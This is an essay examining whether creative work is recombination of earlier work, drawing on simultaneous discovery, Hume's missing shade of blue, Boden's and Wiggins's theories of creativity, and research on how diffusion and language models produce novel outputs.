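If new ideas are combinations of existing parts, several people should often find the same idea soon after the parts become available. Newton and Leibniz did so with calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did so with natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. In 1936, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proved that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable.

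These cases are some of the best evidence for Ferguson's claim that ideas don't come out of nowhere to a few geniuses. If Newton had died in childhood, mathematicians would still have had calculus. But these cases are weaker evidence that the ideas were only combinations of earlier ones, because people with the same new instrument can also make the same discovery by observation. Several astronomers independently saw sunspots through telescopes around 1611, and they learned about the spots by looking at the Sun, not by recombining what they had read. Famous cases of simultaneous discovery also don't show how many discoveries only one person was close to making.

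Simultaneous discovery is also harder to find in art. Many writers have independently thought of the same plot, but no two novelists have independently written the same novel. Even Church and Turing only reached the same conclusion, Church with a notation for functions and Turing with an imaginary machine, and people remember the machine as the forerunner of the computer. Whether two people made "the same" discovery therefore depends on how much detail we include, which is again the problem of grain.

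### The problem of grain

The claim that writing is remixed from earlier work is trivially true if the reused pieces are letters, since every English text recombines the same 26, but usually false if they are whole paragraphs, which very few texts take from earlier ones.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared Reddit posts and scientific papers with a collection of earlier text containing 334 billion tokens. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were missing from the earlier text, but 98% of the ten-token sequences were. The share of a document that counts as new therefore depends on the length of the sequences compared, and it can rise quickly as they get longer. In a test with whole words and a smaller collection, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that 6% of word pairs in human text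 were new, compared with 31% of three-word sequences.

Even when every part is old, the combination can be extremely hard to find. Suppose a writer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words wants to write a ten-word sentence. Each place has 10,000 choices, so there are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to check them all, which is more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe. Almost all of the sequences are gibberish. If the writer finds a wonderful sentence among them, calling it a recombination of existing words explains almost nothing about how the writer found it, because the gibberish is also a recombination of existing words.

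Grammar and subject rule out most words at every point in a sentence, so writers don't have to search every combination. If only 20 words could sensibly come next each time, there would be 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible ten-word sentences. A writer who borrows larger parts has even fewer combinations to consider. Joining two ready-made phrases from a stock of 10,000 gives only 100 million possibilities.

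This suggests asking how much of the search a work's old parts save, rather than whether the parts are old. A dictionary saves a writer very little, but a familiar plot, a verse form or a standard laboratory method saves a great deal because it is already part of the solution. The maker still has to do the rest of the search, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that invention consisted of this choosing among combinations.

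Counting new sequences of words doesn't measure how creative a piece of writing is. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, sensible and suited to its context. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, about 91% of individual judgments were "not creative", and 79% of the expressions were not judged creative by any writer who read them. This is a reason for caution about measures such as the Creativity Index, which gives a lot of weight to new wording.

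About a quarter of the expressions that a writer judged creative had more familiar wording than average. One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for how it showed the narrator's emotional distance. Its words are among the most common in English, and its originality comes from where the author put the line in the story. A program that only compared short sequences of words would miss that originality.

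### A version worth defending

The remix thesis is most useful at a middle grain, where the parts are things like plots, techniques, chord progressions and experimental methods. The strongest version that is neither trivial nor false is probably this: *most creative work takes from earlier work parts large enough to save much of the search, and most of what is new in it comes from choosing, altering and combining those parts.*

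The claim that most creative work is recombination could have turned out to be wrong, for example if most patents had needed new technology codes or most papers had relied on journals that scientists rarely cite together. It also allows for exceptions, such as Kekulé's change to the rules of organic chemistry. The evidence for it is much better in invention and science than in art. The music studies measure chords and keys, and the prose studies measure wording, so none shows how often composers borrow the plan of a movement or novelists borrow a plot.

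This version is partly encouraging for AI. A model that has learned the same plots and methods as a human writer also starts with much of the search done, and it may know far more plots and methods than any one person, but it still has to do the rest of the search.

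## What recombination may leave out: new elements, new rules and experience

The defensible version of the remix thesis covers only most creative work, so the recombination argument also depends on whether models can match the rest. A creator might think of an element that was in none of the sources, change the rules of a field, or use something from life that nobody had recorded. If human creativity needs any of these and models can't supply it, premise 3 is false.

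### The missing shade of blue

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that the imagination can only compound, transpose, augment or diminish the materials that the senses and experience supply. He thought we imagine a golden mountain by joining the ideas of gold and a mountain, and form the idea of God by taking the goodness and wisdom in our own minds and increasing them without limit. He based this argument on the principle that every simple idea, such as the idea of one shade of red, is a copy of an earlier sensation or feeling. He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea without such a source.

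Hume then gave a counterexample himself. Suppose someone has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If we lay out all the other blues from darkest to lightest, this person will notice a gap, and Hume thought that most people could fill it from imagination. They would then have a simple idea not copied from anything. Hume called the case so "singular" that it gave no reason to change the principle.

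Johnson (1984), in *Hume’s Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, replies that the case isn't singular, because we can arrange any simple ideas in a series, musical notes as easily as blues, so people could reach any of them in the same way. Nelson (1989), in *Hume’s Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, defends Hume by arguing that he only wanted an exception we can *conceive*, to show that his principle is a factual claim about people and not true by definition. Nelson concedes that most readers think they could actually supply the missing shade.

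Filling the gap may be a kind of recombination. Perhaps the person notices how much lighter each blue is than the one before and applies the same step to the shade just before the gap. Johnson objects that this explains how the new idea arises but leaves it an exception to Hume's principle. Lightening a blue is arguably a way of diminishing it, which is one of Hume's four operations. But *Critique of first argument against the thesis*, a web page on the same passage, points out that a shade between blue and green fits none of the four, because it isn't a weaker blue and doesn't seem to be blue and green joined together.

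A remix theorist can answer that recombination includes altering existing parts, and that the person has altered a familiar blue. This accounts for the missing shade, but it makes recombination too broad. Hume observed that we can pass from any colour to a completely different one by steps too small to notice. If each step counts as altering a part, someone who had only ever seen blue could reach red by recombination, which nobody believes. The missing shade is easy to imagine because the shades on either side nearly determine it. As the last section put it, the old parts remove nearly all of the search. They remove much less of it when the new element lies beyond the end of the series.

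Image models can fill gaps like this. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, trained a diffusion model on 60,000 photographs of celebrities, filtered to keep only faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. Without steering, the model produced the same two extremes. When it was steered towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at the same time, it produced faint smiles. Some faint smiles might have slipped through the filter, so the researchers also ran a cleaner test with pictures of a white dot on a black square. In the training pictures, the dot was always in the leftmost or rightmost fifth of the square. With the same steering, 78% of the new pictures had the dot in between.

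Deschenaux and colleagues distinguish this from combination. A model trained on smiling people with long hair and frowning people with short hair can combine the two to make a smiling person with short hair, but both the smile and the short hair were in its training data, unlike the faint smile. The researchers also found that some gaps can be filled in more than one way, since halfway between blond and black hair could be brown hair or hair that is half blond and half black. They left open whether a model can go far beyond the ends of a series without new examples, though an early trial produced faces with green lips.

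However, a faint smile isn't a simple idea in Hume's sense. A shade of blue isn't one for an image model either, because an image file stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue. The missing shade is therefore an unused mixture of those three colours, and new elements of this kind are less of an obstacle for a machine than they were for Hume's theory.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks generative models can explain how the imagination works, which Hume could not. In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, he describes networks that represent each picture as a position in a space with many dimensions. Moving along one dimension might rotate an object, and the network can draw it in poses that were not in its training pictures. Moving along others combines features, as in Hume's winged horses. If human imagination works similarly, the missing shade needs no special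 explanation, because the process that joins gold to a mountain also fills gaps.

### Rules as things to search for

Boden's transformational creativity, which changes the rules themselves, is a more serious candidate for what recombination leaves out. The old rules excluded the benzene ring, so it did not fill a gap between two known molecules. It is an open question whether changing such rules is a different kind of activity from working within them.

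In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006) restated Boden's theory in mathematical terms. The main parts are:

- *U*, the universe, which contains every possible item, finished or unfinished.
- *R*, the rules that define a style or field. The items in *U* that obey *R* make up what Boden calls a conceptual space.
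- *T*, the search strategy, which is how a particular creator gets from one item to the next.
- *E*, the evaluation, which picks out the items worth having.

Suppose a style consists of four-note tunes on a five-note scale. *R* then allows 5⁴, or 625, tunes. A composer whose only technique is to move to the next note up or down can write just 24 of them. To write the others, the composer needs a better *T* but no new rules. Wiggins thinks Boden blurred this distinction. An expert organist and a struggling student follow the same rules when they harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, but they have very different techniques.

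Now suppose the composer changes the rules to allow seven notes, which raises the number of possible tunes to 2,401. In Boden's terms, this is a (modest) transformation. But an octave on the piano has twelve notes, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to choose which notes a style allows. By changing the scale, the composer has moved from one of these 4,096 rule sets to another. Wiggins's general point is that we can write rules down in a language, so the possible rule sets form a space of their own, *L*. Leaving out some technical parts, the two activities have the same form:

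exploring: ⟨*U*, *R*, *T*, *E*⟩

changing the rules: ⟨*L*, *R*ₗ, *T*ₗ, *E*ₗ⟩

The second line has its own rules for what counts as a rule set, its own search method and its own evaluation, so changing the rules is exploration at a higher level, among possible rule sets.

Wiggins also argues that changing the rules isn't always the greater achievement. A rule change might admit only one extra item, while an item the old rules already allowed might be extremely hard to find and more valuable. Ritchie (2006) is more critical in *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, finding the terms "conceptual space" and "transformation" too vague to support testable claims.

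Wiggins's result weakens the claim that transformation differs in kind, but it follows partly from the definitions. *U* contains everything anyone could think of, so every discovery counts as finding something in it. Knowing that the benzene ring was in *U* would not have helped Kekulé find it.

Searching for new rules can also take much more work than searching for new items. Wiggins counts a rule change as valuable if it lets in new items that are valuable under *E*, so a creator may have to search through the items a rule set allows just to judge that one set. A computer could try all 4,096 scales, but most fields have far more possible rules than that, and trying one out can take years.

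Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani ran into this problem in a later test of their rule-altering procedure. On 100 tasks that asked for a scientific hypothesis, using the fairly small model Qwen3-14B, the procedure ranked sixth of seven methods. In some of the failures, the model chose a promising change to the rules but then wrote a hypothesis that ignored its consequences. When the researchers made the model work out a consequence first, the procedure's average rank on the failed cases they retried improved from 7 to 2.5.

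*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) offers a way to measure how much there is to think through. It represents a field as a network in which each rule is linked to the rules it depends on, and scores a rule by how many others depend on it. The paper proves that the highest score always belongs to an axiom, a rule that depends on no other. If a rule isn't an axiom, it depends on a deeper rule, and everything that depends on the first rule also depends on the deeper one, so the deeper rule scores higher.

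In Newton's physics, for example, the formula for momentum, *p* = *mv*, depended on absolute space and time. Einstein gave those up, so the formula had to become:

*p* = *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two formulas agree almost exactly, but at 60% of the speed of light the new one gives 25% more momentum. The score provides a partial answer to Boden's problem of telling deep changes from superficial ones, at least in fields whose rules can be written out formally. As Schapiro and colleagues say, it explains why a change mattered and not how anyone thought of it.

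Even if Wiggins is right that transformation is exploration, that doesn't show it is recombination. Boden already held in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that exploration and transformation are more like each other than either is like combination. A remix theorist would still have to show that new rules come from joining or altering old ones.

### Three changes of rules

Linear perspective, twelve-tone music and non-Euclidean geometry are good tests because each seems to break with what came before.

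| Change | Inherited | Not inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Linear perspective (Florence, early 1400s) | Greek and Arabic theories of how sight lines reach the eye; painters' habit of making receding lines converge | One rule that fixes the drawn size of everything by its distance from a single viewpoint |
| Twelve-tone music (Vienna, early 1920s) | The twelve notes; playing a theme backwards or upside down; instruments, rhythms and dance forms | The rule that an ordering of all twelve notes, instead of a key, governs the pitches of a piece |
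| Non-Euclidean geometry (1820s and 1830s) | Euclid's other postulates; methods of proof; theorems from failed attempts to prove the parallel postulate | Acceptance that a geometry without that postulate is legitimate |

Linear perspective is the best example for the view that new work is remixed from earlier work, because it combined optics with painting, and both already existed. The architect Filippo Brunelleschi demonstrated it, and Leon Battista Alberti described a method in 1435. Alberti treated a picture as a window and placed each object where the line from it to the painter's eye would cross the glass, so a figure twice as far away should be half as tall. But Brunelleschi tested the result against the world rather than against other pictures. He had viewers look through a hole in his painting of the Florence Baptistery to see the painting reflected in a mirror, so that they could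 compare it with the building itself.

Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone method also has old ingredients. A composer arranges the twelve notes in a row and can use the row forwards, backwards, upside down, or both backwards and upside down. Each of these four versions can start on any of the twelve notes, which gives 48 forms. Composers had treated themes in these ways for centuries, and Schoenberg had already been writing music without a key for more than a decade. Josef Hauer, another composer in Vienna, developed a different twelve-note method at about the same time, so this looks like another case of simultaneous discovery.

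The standard for judging Schoenberg's music is harder to trace to earlier work. Wiggins points out that chemists could accept Kekulé's ring by a standard they already had, which was whether it explained the chemical data. Listeners who wanted melodies in a key had no such reason to accept Schoenberg. Tonal harmony has remained common long after modernism arrived, and Wiggins attributes such splits to creators who judge by different standards. Wiggins left for later work the question of how a new discovery changes *E*, the standard of evaluation.

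For AI, changing the standard for judging work may be harder than changing the rules for making it. A model could easily propose Schoenberg's twelve-tone rule, but if its post-training rewarded only what most listeners liked in 1920, it would also have learned to discard the results. Human composers learn from audiences too, and most of them have not changed the standard as Schoenberg did.

The history of non-Euclidean geometry shows most clearly that having the parts of a new idea is different from deciding to accept them. Euclid's parallel postulate is equivalent to saying that for any line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point is parallel to the first. In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri assumed the postulate was false and tried to derive a contradiction. He derived many results that mathematicians now recognise as theorems of non-Euclidean geometry, but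 rejected them as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently assumed that there is more than one parallel and accepted the consequences, including triangles whose angles add up to less than 180 degrees.

Saccheri therefore had most of the parts and had made the crucial alteration. Bolyai and Lobachevsky recombined existing mathematics, but so did Saccheri, who reached the opposite verdict. In all three cases, joining and altering can explain the content of the new rules but not why someone decided the result was worth keeping, so the evidence on selection matters a great deal to the recombination argument.

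### Material from outside the archive

Hume supports remix theorists on what the imagination does, but disagrees with them about where its materials come from. He says they come from sensation and feeling, whereas remix theorists say they come from earlier work. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), Boden likewise grounds creativity in everyday abilities, including perception and memory.

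The remix thesis can't be true of all creative work, because the first pictures had no earlier pictures to draw on. New material has also kept arriving since then. When Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* in 1665, he had earlier work to imitate, such as the conventions of engraving and scientific description. He even borrowed an old word for small rooms, "cells", to name the tiny compartments he saw in a slice of cork. But he learned about the compartments by looking, like the astronomers who saw sunspots. A reader of earlier books might have guessed that the compartments were there, but would have had no way to tell whether the guess was right.

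Tools and bodies can also provide material. Johnson describes mixing paints and getting a colour that nobody present could have imagined beforehand. He also says that when he sight-reads on the trombone, he sometimes can't hear the next note in his head until he has set the slide and his lips and played it. Johnson doesn't find such cases philosophically puzzling, because the equipment produces the colour or the note, not the mind. But they matter a good deal for a theory of culture, because a painter who keeps an accidental colour has added something to art that came from the behaviour of pigments rather than from another painting.

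A remix theorist can reply that individual creators often manage without first-hand experience. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended, but *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895) convinced some readers that he had fought in it. He had read and heard what veterans remembered. This reply defends the modest reading of the remix thesis but not the total one, because the veterans' accounts drew on their own experience of the war.

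Language models are in much the same position as Crane, because their training data contain an enormous amount of other people's experience. Descriptions can pass on how sensations relate to one another, even if they can't pass on the sensations. Hume held that a blind person can form no notion of colours, and that someone who has never tasted wine has no notion of its flavour, but people who have been blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue. Descriptions may likewise be enough for a model to write well about wine that others have tasted, but they won't show how a new vintage tastes.

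Hume also thought that a blind person who gained sight would gain ideas of colour, because the new sense would open an "inlet" for them. Defenders of AI can make a similar reply, since nothing confines a machine to text. Image models already learn from photographs, which record the light from a scene even if nobody has ever painted it. AlphaGo played against itself and encountered positions that no human game had contained. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, used earlier results to choose later experiments, and found a much more active catalyst for producing hydrogen from water. A search algorithm, not a generative model, chose the experiments, but it obtained facts that were in no archive. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani suggest connecting language models that reason creatively to experiments and feedback in a similar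 way.

Experience is therefore a good objection to the total reading of the remix thesis, but a weaker one to machine creativity. It counts against a model that has only its training data, because the model lacks information about anything that happened after the data were collected or that nobody wrote down. That matters more for a report from a new war than for a sonnet about jealousy, which may need little that poets haven't already recorded. Sensors also provide only some of what people mean by experience. A chemical sensor could measure the acids and sugars in the new vintage, but Hume was writing about its taste, and some critics think that an artist must have felt something to have anything to express.

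## How image models make new pictures from old ones

Image models produce pictures that nobody has made before. For fairly simple diffusion models, Kamb and Ganguli can explain where these pictures come from well enough to predict individual pictures. Their theory starts from a perfectly trained model, which could only reproduce its training pictures.

### Why a perfect model only copies

Each time a diffusion model removes some noise, its network estimates what the clean picture would look like, and the program moves the noisy picture a little way towards that estimate. For any finite set of training pictures, there is a formula for the most accurate estimate possible. This *ideal denoiser* is a weighted average of the training pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, give a simple form of it:

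estimate = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2σ²)

Each *y*ᵢ is a training picture, *d*ᵢ is its distance from the noisy picture, and σ is the amount of noise. The squared distance, *d*ᵢ², is the sum of the squared differences between the two pictures' pixels. The more a training picture differs from the noisy one, the less it counts, and this effect gets stronger as the noise falls.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, a cat with *d*² = 6 and a truck with *d*² = 10. When σ is 2, the cat gets 62% of the weight and the truck gets 38%, so the estimate is a blurry mixture. When σ is 0.5, the cat gets 99.97%. Moving the noisy picture towards the cat also raises the cat's weight, which makes the next estimate even more like the cat, until only the cat is left. Real pictures have thousands of pixels, so their distances differ by far more than this, and one picture usually gets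 nearly all the weight while there is still a lot of noise.

Image models can be original only because they fall short of this ideal. Most ways of falling short would produce rubbish, so a theory has to explain why the models still produce images that look like shoes and faces.

### Two limits that produce a mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process a picture by passing small filters over it. This limits the networks in two ways. *Locality* means that the estimate for each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. *Equivariance* means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies, so shifting the noisy picture to the left shifts the estimate with it.

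Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate that a denoiser can make within these limits. The formula is almost the same, except that it compares neighbourhoods instead of whole pictures and gives each pixel its own set of weights. One corner of the noisy picture can therefore become more like the cat while the opposite corner becomes more like the truck.

With equivariance alone, the denoiser could only produce training pictures shifted up, down or sideways. With locality alone, it can mix patches from different pictures, but each patch has to stay where it was in the original. With both limits, it can mix patches and also move them, so a patch from the bottom left of one picture can appear at the top right of a new one.

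They also proved that each pixel in the finished picture has exactly the colour of the central pixel in the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Because the surroundings of neighbouring pixels overlap, adjacent patches have to fit together fairly well, so the result is a mosaic without obvious joins.

The smallest example has two training pictures of four by four pixels, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can only return one of these two. If we shrink the neighbourhood to a single pixel, each of the 16 pixels turns black or white depending only on its own starting noise. This gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible pictures, and all but two are new.

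Nearly all possible pictures that differ from the training pictures look like static. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) distinguishes *novelty*, which means not copying the training pictures, from *fidelity*, which means resembling the kind of picture the model is supposed to make. Pure noise has only novelty, and a copy of a training picture has only fidelity. Researchers say that a diffusion model *generalizes* when its pictures have both. This is close to the standard definition of creativity as novelty plus value, but fidelity doesn't guarantee value, since a picture can resemble its kind and still be dull.

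Kamb and Ganguli's own version of the example uses neighbourhoods of three pixels by three, with the edges of the picture wrapping round. Each pixel has to match the majority colour of its neighbourhood. A picture that is half black and half white passes this test. A single black pixel on a white background fails it, because the other eight pixels in its neighbourhood are white. The size of the neighbourhood determines the size of the pieces being recombined. Larger pieces allow fewer new pictures but preserve more of what made the old ones coherent.

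### Predicting shoes, faces and extra arms

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two types of convolutional network on four standard collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity faces, and a mixture of animals and vehicles. They gave each network and their equations the same starting noise, then compared the results pixel by pixel using *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median *r*² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each collection, and no network's median was below 0.89.

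The equations relied partly on the networks, because the researchers adjusted the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level to suit the trained network. This hardly weakens the result, since one number per noise level can't contain the details of a particular shoe. The neighbourhoods were large at first and shrank as the noise cleared, which means that the networks determined the rough layout of a picture before its details.

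On the faces, one type of network fitted the theory better without equivariance, possibly because eyes and mouths are in roughly the same place in every portrait. For some tasks, the patch equations can replace a trained network. According to *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a patch formula that needs no training generates new images from a single picture as well as earlier trained models do, or better.

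The theory also explains why early AI pictures often showed people with extra fingers. These pictures reminded Kamb of how embryos develop, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025). Cells respond to their neighbours without a plan of the whole body, and occasionally a hand grows an extra finger. Kamb and Ganguli's networks trained on pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and their equations produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in the process, the neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, in a picture 28 pixels wide. An area that small doesn't show how many sleeves a shirt already has, so a sleeve can form in one place however many are forming elsewhere.

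Locality therefore causes both the originality and the mistakes. Three-legged trousers are a new combination of old patches, just as a good new shoe is, and the network does not check the number of legs. The starting noise determines which combination appears, so any choice between the shoe and the trousers has to be made after the pictures are generated.

### Models that look beyond the neighbourhood

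Most current image generators also use *attention*, which lets the estimate for one part of a picture draw on any other part and so breaks the assumption of locality. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their equations, unchanged, to a network with attention, the median *r*² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser on the same pictures. The patch theory therefore still explained a good deal. In the largest group of results, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the predicted mosaic, often by smoothing the background around it. Some mistakes remained. Kamb's conference slides include a dog whose three eyes line up with features of the predicted mosaic.

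The theory is more accurate early in training. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, tested a version of it on networks with attention, including diffusion transformers, which rely on attention much more heavily than the others do. The median *r*² peaked at roughly 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 passes through the training pictures, then slowly declined. These networks apparently first make patch mosaics, then learn something the theory doesn't cover. A commercial generator is hard to place on this curve because it trains on far more pictures but usually trains on each one fewer times.

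To study what attention contributes, *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) measured how accurately a trained model restored one patch of a noisy picture when it could see only some of the other patches. When there was a lot of noise, the nearest patches worked about as well as any others. When there was little noise, the model did better with patches that attention had selected for that particular picture. To finish one eye in a portrait, for example, a model might use the other eye. Models with attention still work from parts of the picture, but the useful parts don't have to be next to each other, and they change with the subject.

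There is some evidence that locality matters in large generators too. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written requests. The paper replaced every layer that connected each part of the picture to all the others with a layer that covered only a window 13 positions wide. The pictures were still coherent and of high quality. However, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, and in its coarsest layers a window of 13 positions can cover the whole picture. The written request also still reached every part of the picture, which may have helped keep distant parts consistent.

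### When models start to copy

Many image networks are large enough to memorize their training pictures, so the design of the network can't be the only reason they make new ones. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the length of training also matters a great deal. They trained networks on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small grey portraits of celebrities. With a network of fixed size, good pictures appeared after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits there were. The number of steps before copying began rose in proportion to the number of portraits, from about 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits to 3 million for 10,000. A network therefore makes good, new pictures if its training stops after the pictures become good but before copying begins.

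Copying still began later with larger sets when the networks had seen every portrait equally often, so repetition doesn't explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues think the cause is that networks first learn smooth, broad patterns, which hardly depend on which portraits are in the set, and take much longer to learn the sharp pull towards each individual portrait. This fits well with Chen's account, which attributes novelty to smoothing.

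Hunt and colleagues derived a more exact rule for when their patch equations copy a training picture. The equations copy if a noisy patch contains enough information to identify which training picture it came from, and otherwise they produce something new. Identifying one picture in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and one in a million takes about 20, so a patch with 15 bits leads to copying with 1,000 training pictures but not with a million. Patches contain more information as the noise clears, so the neighbourhood has to shrink to avoid copying. Kamb and Ganguli observed this shrinkage.

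Large image generators sometimes copy their training data. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a "non-negligible portion" of it. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) used small photographs and portraits to show that the same model can copy some training pictures and make new pictures from others. The networks were most likely to copy a training picture when few others closely resembled it, and they tended to blend pictures that had many similar ones around them.

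Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They used strings of symbols from an invented grammar so that they could identify every part, and found that networks copied strings made of common parts first. Portraits with common features showed the same pattern. The two teams measured different things, since a face can have common features and still not closely match any other pixel by pixel. But the disagreement may be real. Merger and Goldt found that their networks copied portraits with hats more often than those without, and attribute this to the greater variety of the pictures with hats.

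Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also found a stage between originality and copying. Before the networks reproduced whole strings, they reproduced parts of them more often than chance would predict, and they overused the most common parts. Their portrait networks went through a similar stage, in which common facial features became more frequent. The researchers call this output "slop". Each picture may be new, but the set is blander than the pictures the network learned from. A check for copied pictures would not detect this problem, which affects whether AI can match the variety of a culture.

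Such a check can also miss subtler influences. Kaiser and Kollmann compared a model's unfinished pictures with its training pictures and with similar pictures that weren't in its training set. As training went on, the unfinished pictures came to resemble the training pictures more than the others, whether or not the model ended up copying any training pictures.

Researchers disagree about how much this work has settled. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalize at all. Marion and Wu think we now largely know why large models don't copy much: training on a huge set of pictures ends long before copying would begin. But they think present theories don't explain what the models learn before then, or why the results are good.

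Marion and Wu's own experiments support them. With more training pictures, networks made better pictures and took longer to start copying. Larger networks also made better pictures but started copying sooner, so quality doesn't depend simply on the ratio of network size to training set size. In some runs, the pictures improved, got worse and then improved again, which none of the theories had led the researchers to expect. They did not see this in similar experiments on a larger collection, and they don't know what causes it. The usual measures of picture quality did not help detect copies, because they gave nearly the same score whether the output was compared with the training pictures or with unseen ones.

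### How far "collage" fits

Critics of AI art often call its pictures collages. This is a fair description of what small convolutional networks produce, since equations that only match and combine patches of the training pictures can predict most of their output. It describes how the networks work less well, because the equations need the training pictures at hand, while a trained network makes a picture without consulting them. Kang and colleagues think retrieval from training pictures is too restrictive a description of a diffusion transformer, which uses patterns stored in its weights.

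They also moved components between models that had learned related kinds of face. Moving the component that determines which patches matter didn't change the look of the faces very much, while moving the components that turn those patches into pixels brought over the other model's look. Unlike a box of cuttings, these models seem to store how the parts of a face relate to one another partly separately from what the parts look like.

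"Collage" also suggests that each piece comes from a particular source. Hunt and colleagues trained pairs of networks on two sets of pictures with none in common. Given the same noise, both networks made nearly identical new pictures. A paper collage would change completely if its maker switched to a different pile of magazines, but the networks' pictures hardly changed, presumably because either set contained plenty of suitable patches. Using such a common patch is more like using an ordinary word than like Daft Punk's use of Eddie Johns's song. This defence doesn't cover pictures that a model has memorized, which do depend on particular originals.

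In Quanta Magazine, the machine learning researcher Benjamin Hoover suggests that people may not be so different from image models, since they also assemble things from what they have experienced, dreamed and seen. That may be true at some level, but Kamb and Ganguli did no experiments on people, so their results provide little evidence either way. A painter who accidentally gave a pair of trousers three legs would probably notice. If people do recombine what they have seen, the parts they use must often be things like legs and trousers, not just patches five pixels wide.

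Large generators that work from written requests must combine things at that level too, but the theory explains much less about them. The physicist Giulio Biroli told Quanta Magazine that Kamb and Ganguli's paper was a very important part of the story but "not the whole story", and Marion and Wu leave models that follow written requests as an open question. Kaiser and Kollmann explain that when a model works from a request, the ideal denoiser's formula averages only the training pictures that fit the request. If no training picture shows a goldfish slurping Coca-Cola on a beach, the formula has nothing to average and gives no answer. DALL·E 2 produced the picture anyway. It may well have used patches of orange scales and wet sand, but patches alone don't explain how the model showed the goldfish drinking.

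## How language models combine what they have read

Language models have to combine ideas all the time, just as a picture of a goldfish drinking Coca-Cola combines ideas as well as patches of colour. In the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", for example, shoes and spies seem unrelated until the last word connects them. A person would probably think of "sneakers" first and build the question around it, but a language model has to write "shoes" and "spies" before the punchline. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict the next token is a poor way to learn to plan ahead like this. The researchers tested the idea with four toy tasks, two for Boden's combinational creativity and two for her exploratory creativity.

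### Planning a punchline

The simplest task, *sibling discovery*, works like the pun. The model learns about a network in which each "parent" (the punchline) has several "children" (the words it connects). The researchers used meaningless symbols, but with words, the parent "pop" might have the children "balloons", "music", "soda" and "grandfathers". A valid answer names two children and then their parent, such as "balloons, music, pop". With five parents and four children each, there are 5 × 4 × 3, or 60, valid answers. A model trained on half of them can produce the rest if it learns which children belong to which parent.

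The score is the share of a model's answers that are valid and absent from the training data, counting repeated answers only once. Suppose a model gives ten answers. Four copy training examples, one is invalid because it joins children of different parents, and five are valid and new, but two of those five are identical. That leaves four distinct new answers, so the model scores 40%.

In the other combinational task, the model must produce three symbols that are all linked to one another, which is harder because it has to get three links right at once. The exploratory tasks need no stored facts. In one, the model writes a jumbled list of links that must form a circle when put in order. The list "3→1, 2→3, 1→2" is valid because it can be rearranged as 1→2→3→1. Nagarajan's team compares this to writing a story whose conflict must be resolvable. Changing the numbers but keeping the same jumble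 doesn't count as new, just as renaming a story's characters doesn't give it a new plot.

Next-token training does badly on these tasks because it allows a shortcut. When the model learns to predict a token, it is given all the correct tokens that come before. To predict "pop" after "balloons, music", it only needs to find the parent they share. This is so easy that the model never learns to choose the punchline first. Without that plan, it has to learn which words can follow "balloons" by learning each pair of siblings separately. If each of the five parents had 100 children, there would be 500 links between parents and children but 49,500 ordered pairs of siblings. The model therefore needs far more examples, and it tends to repeat the ones it has seen.

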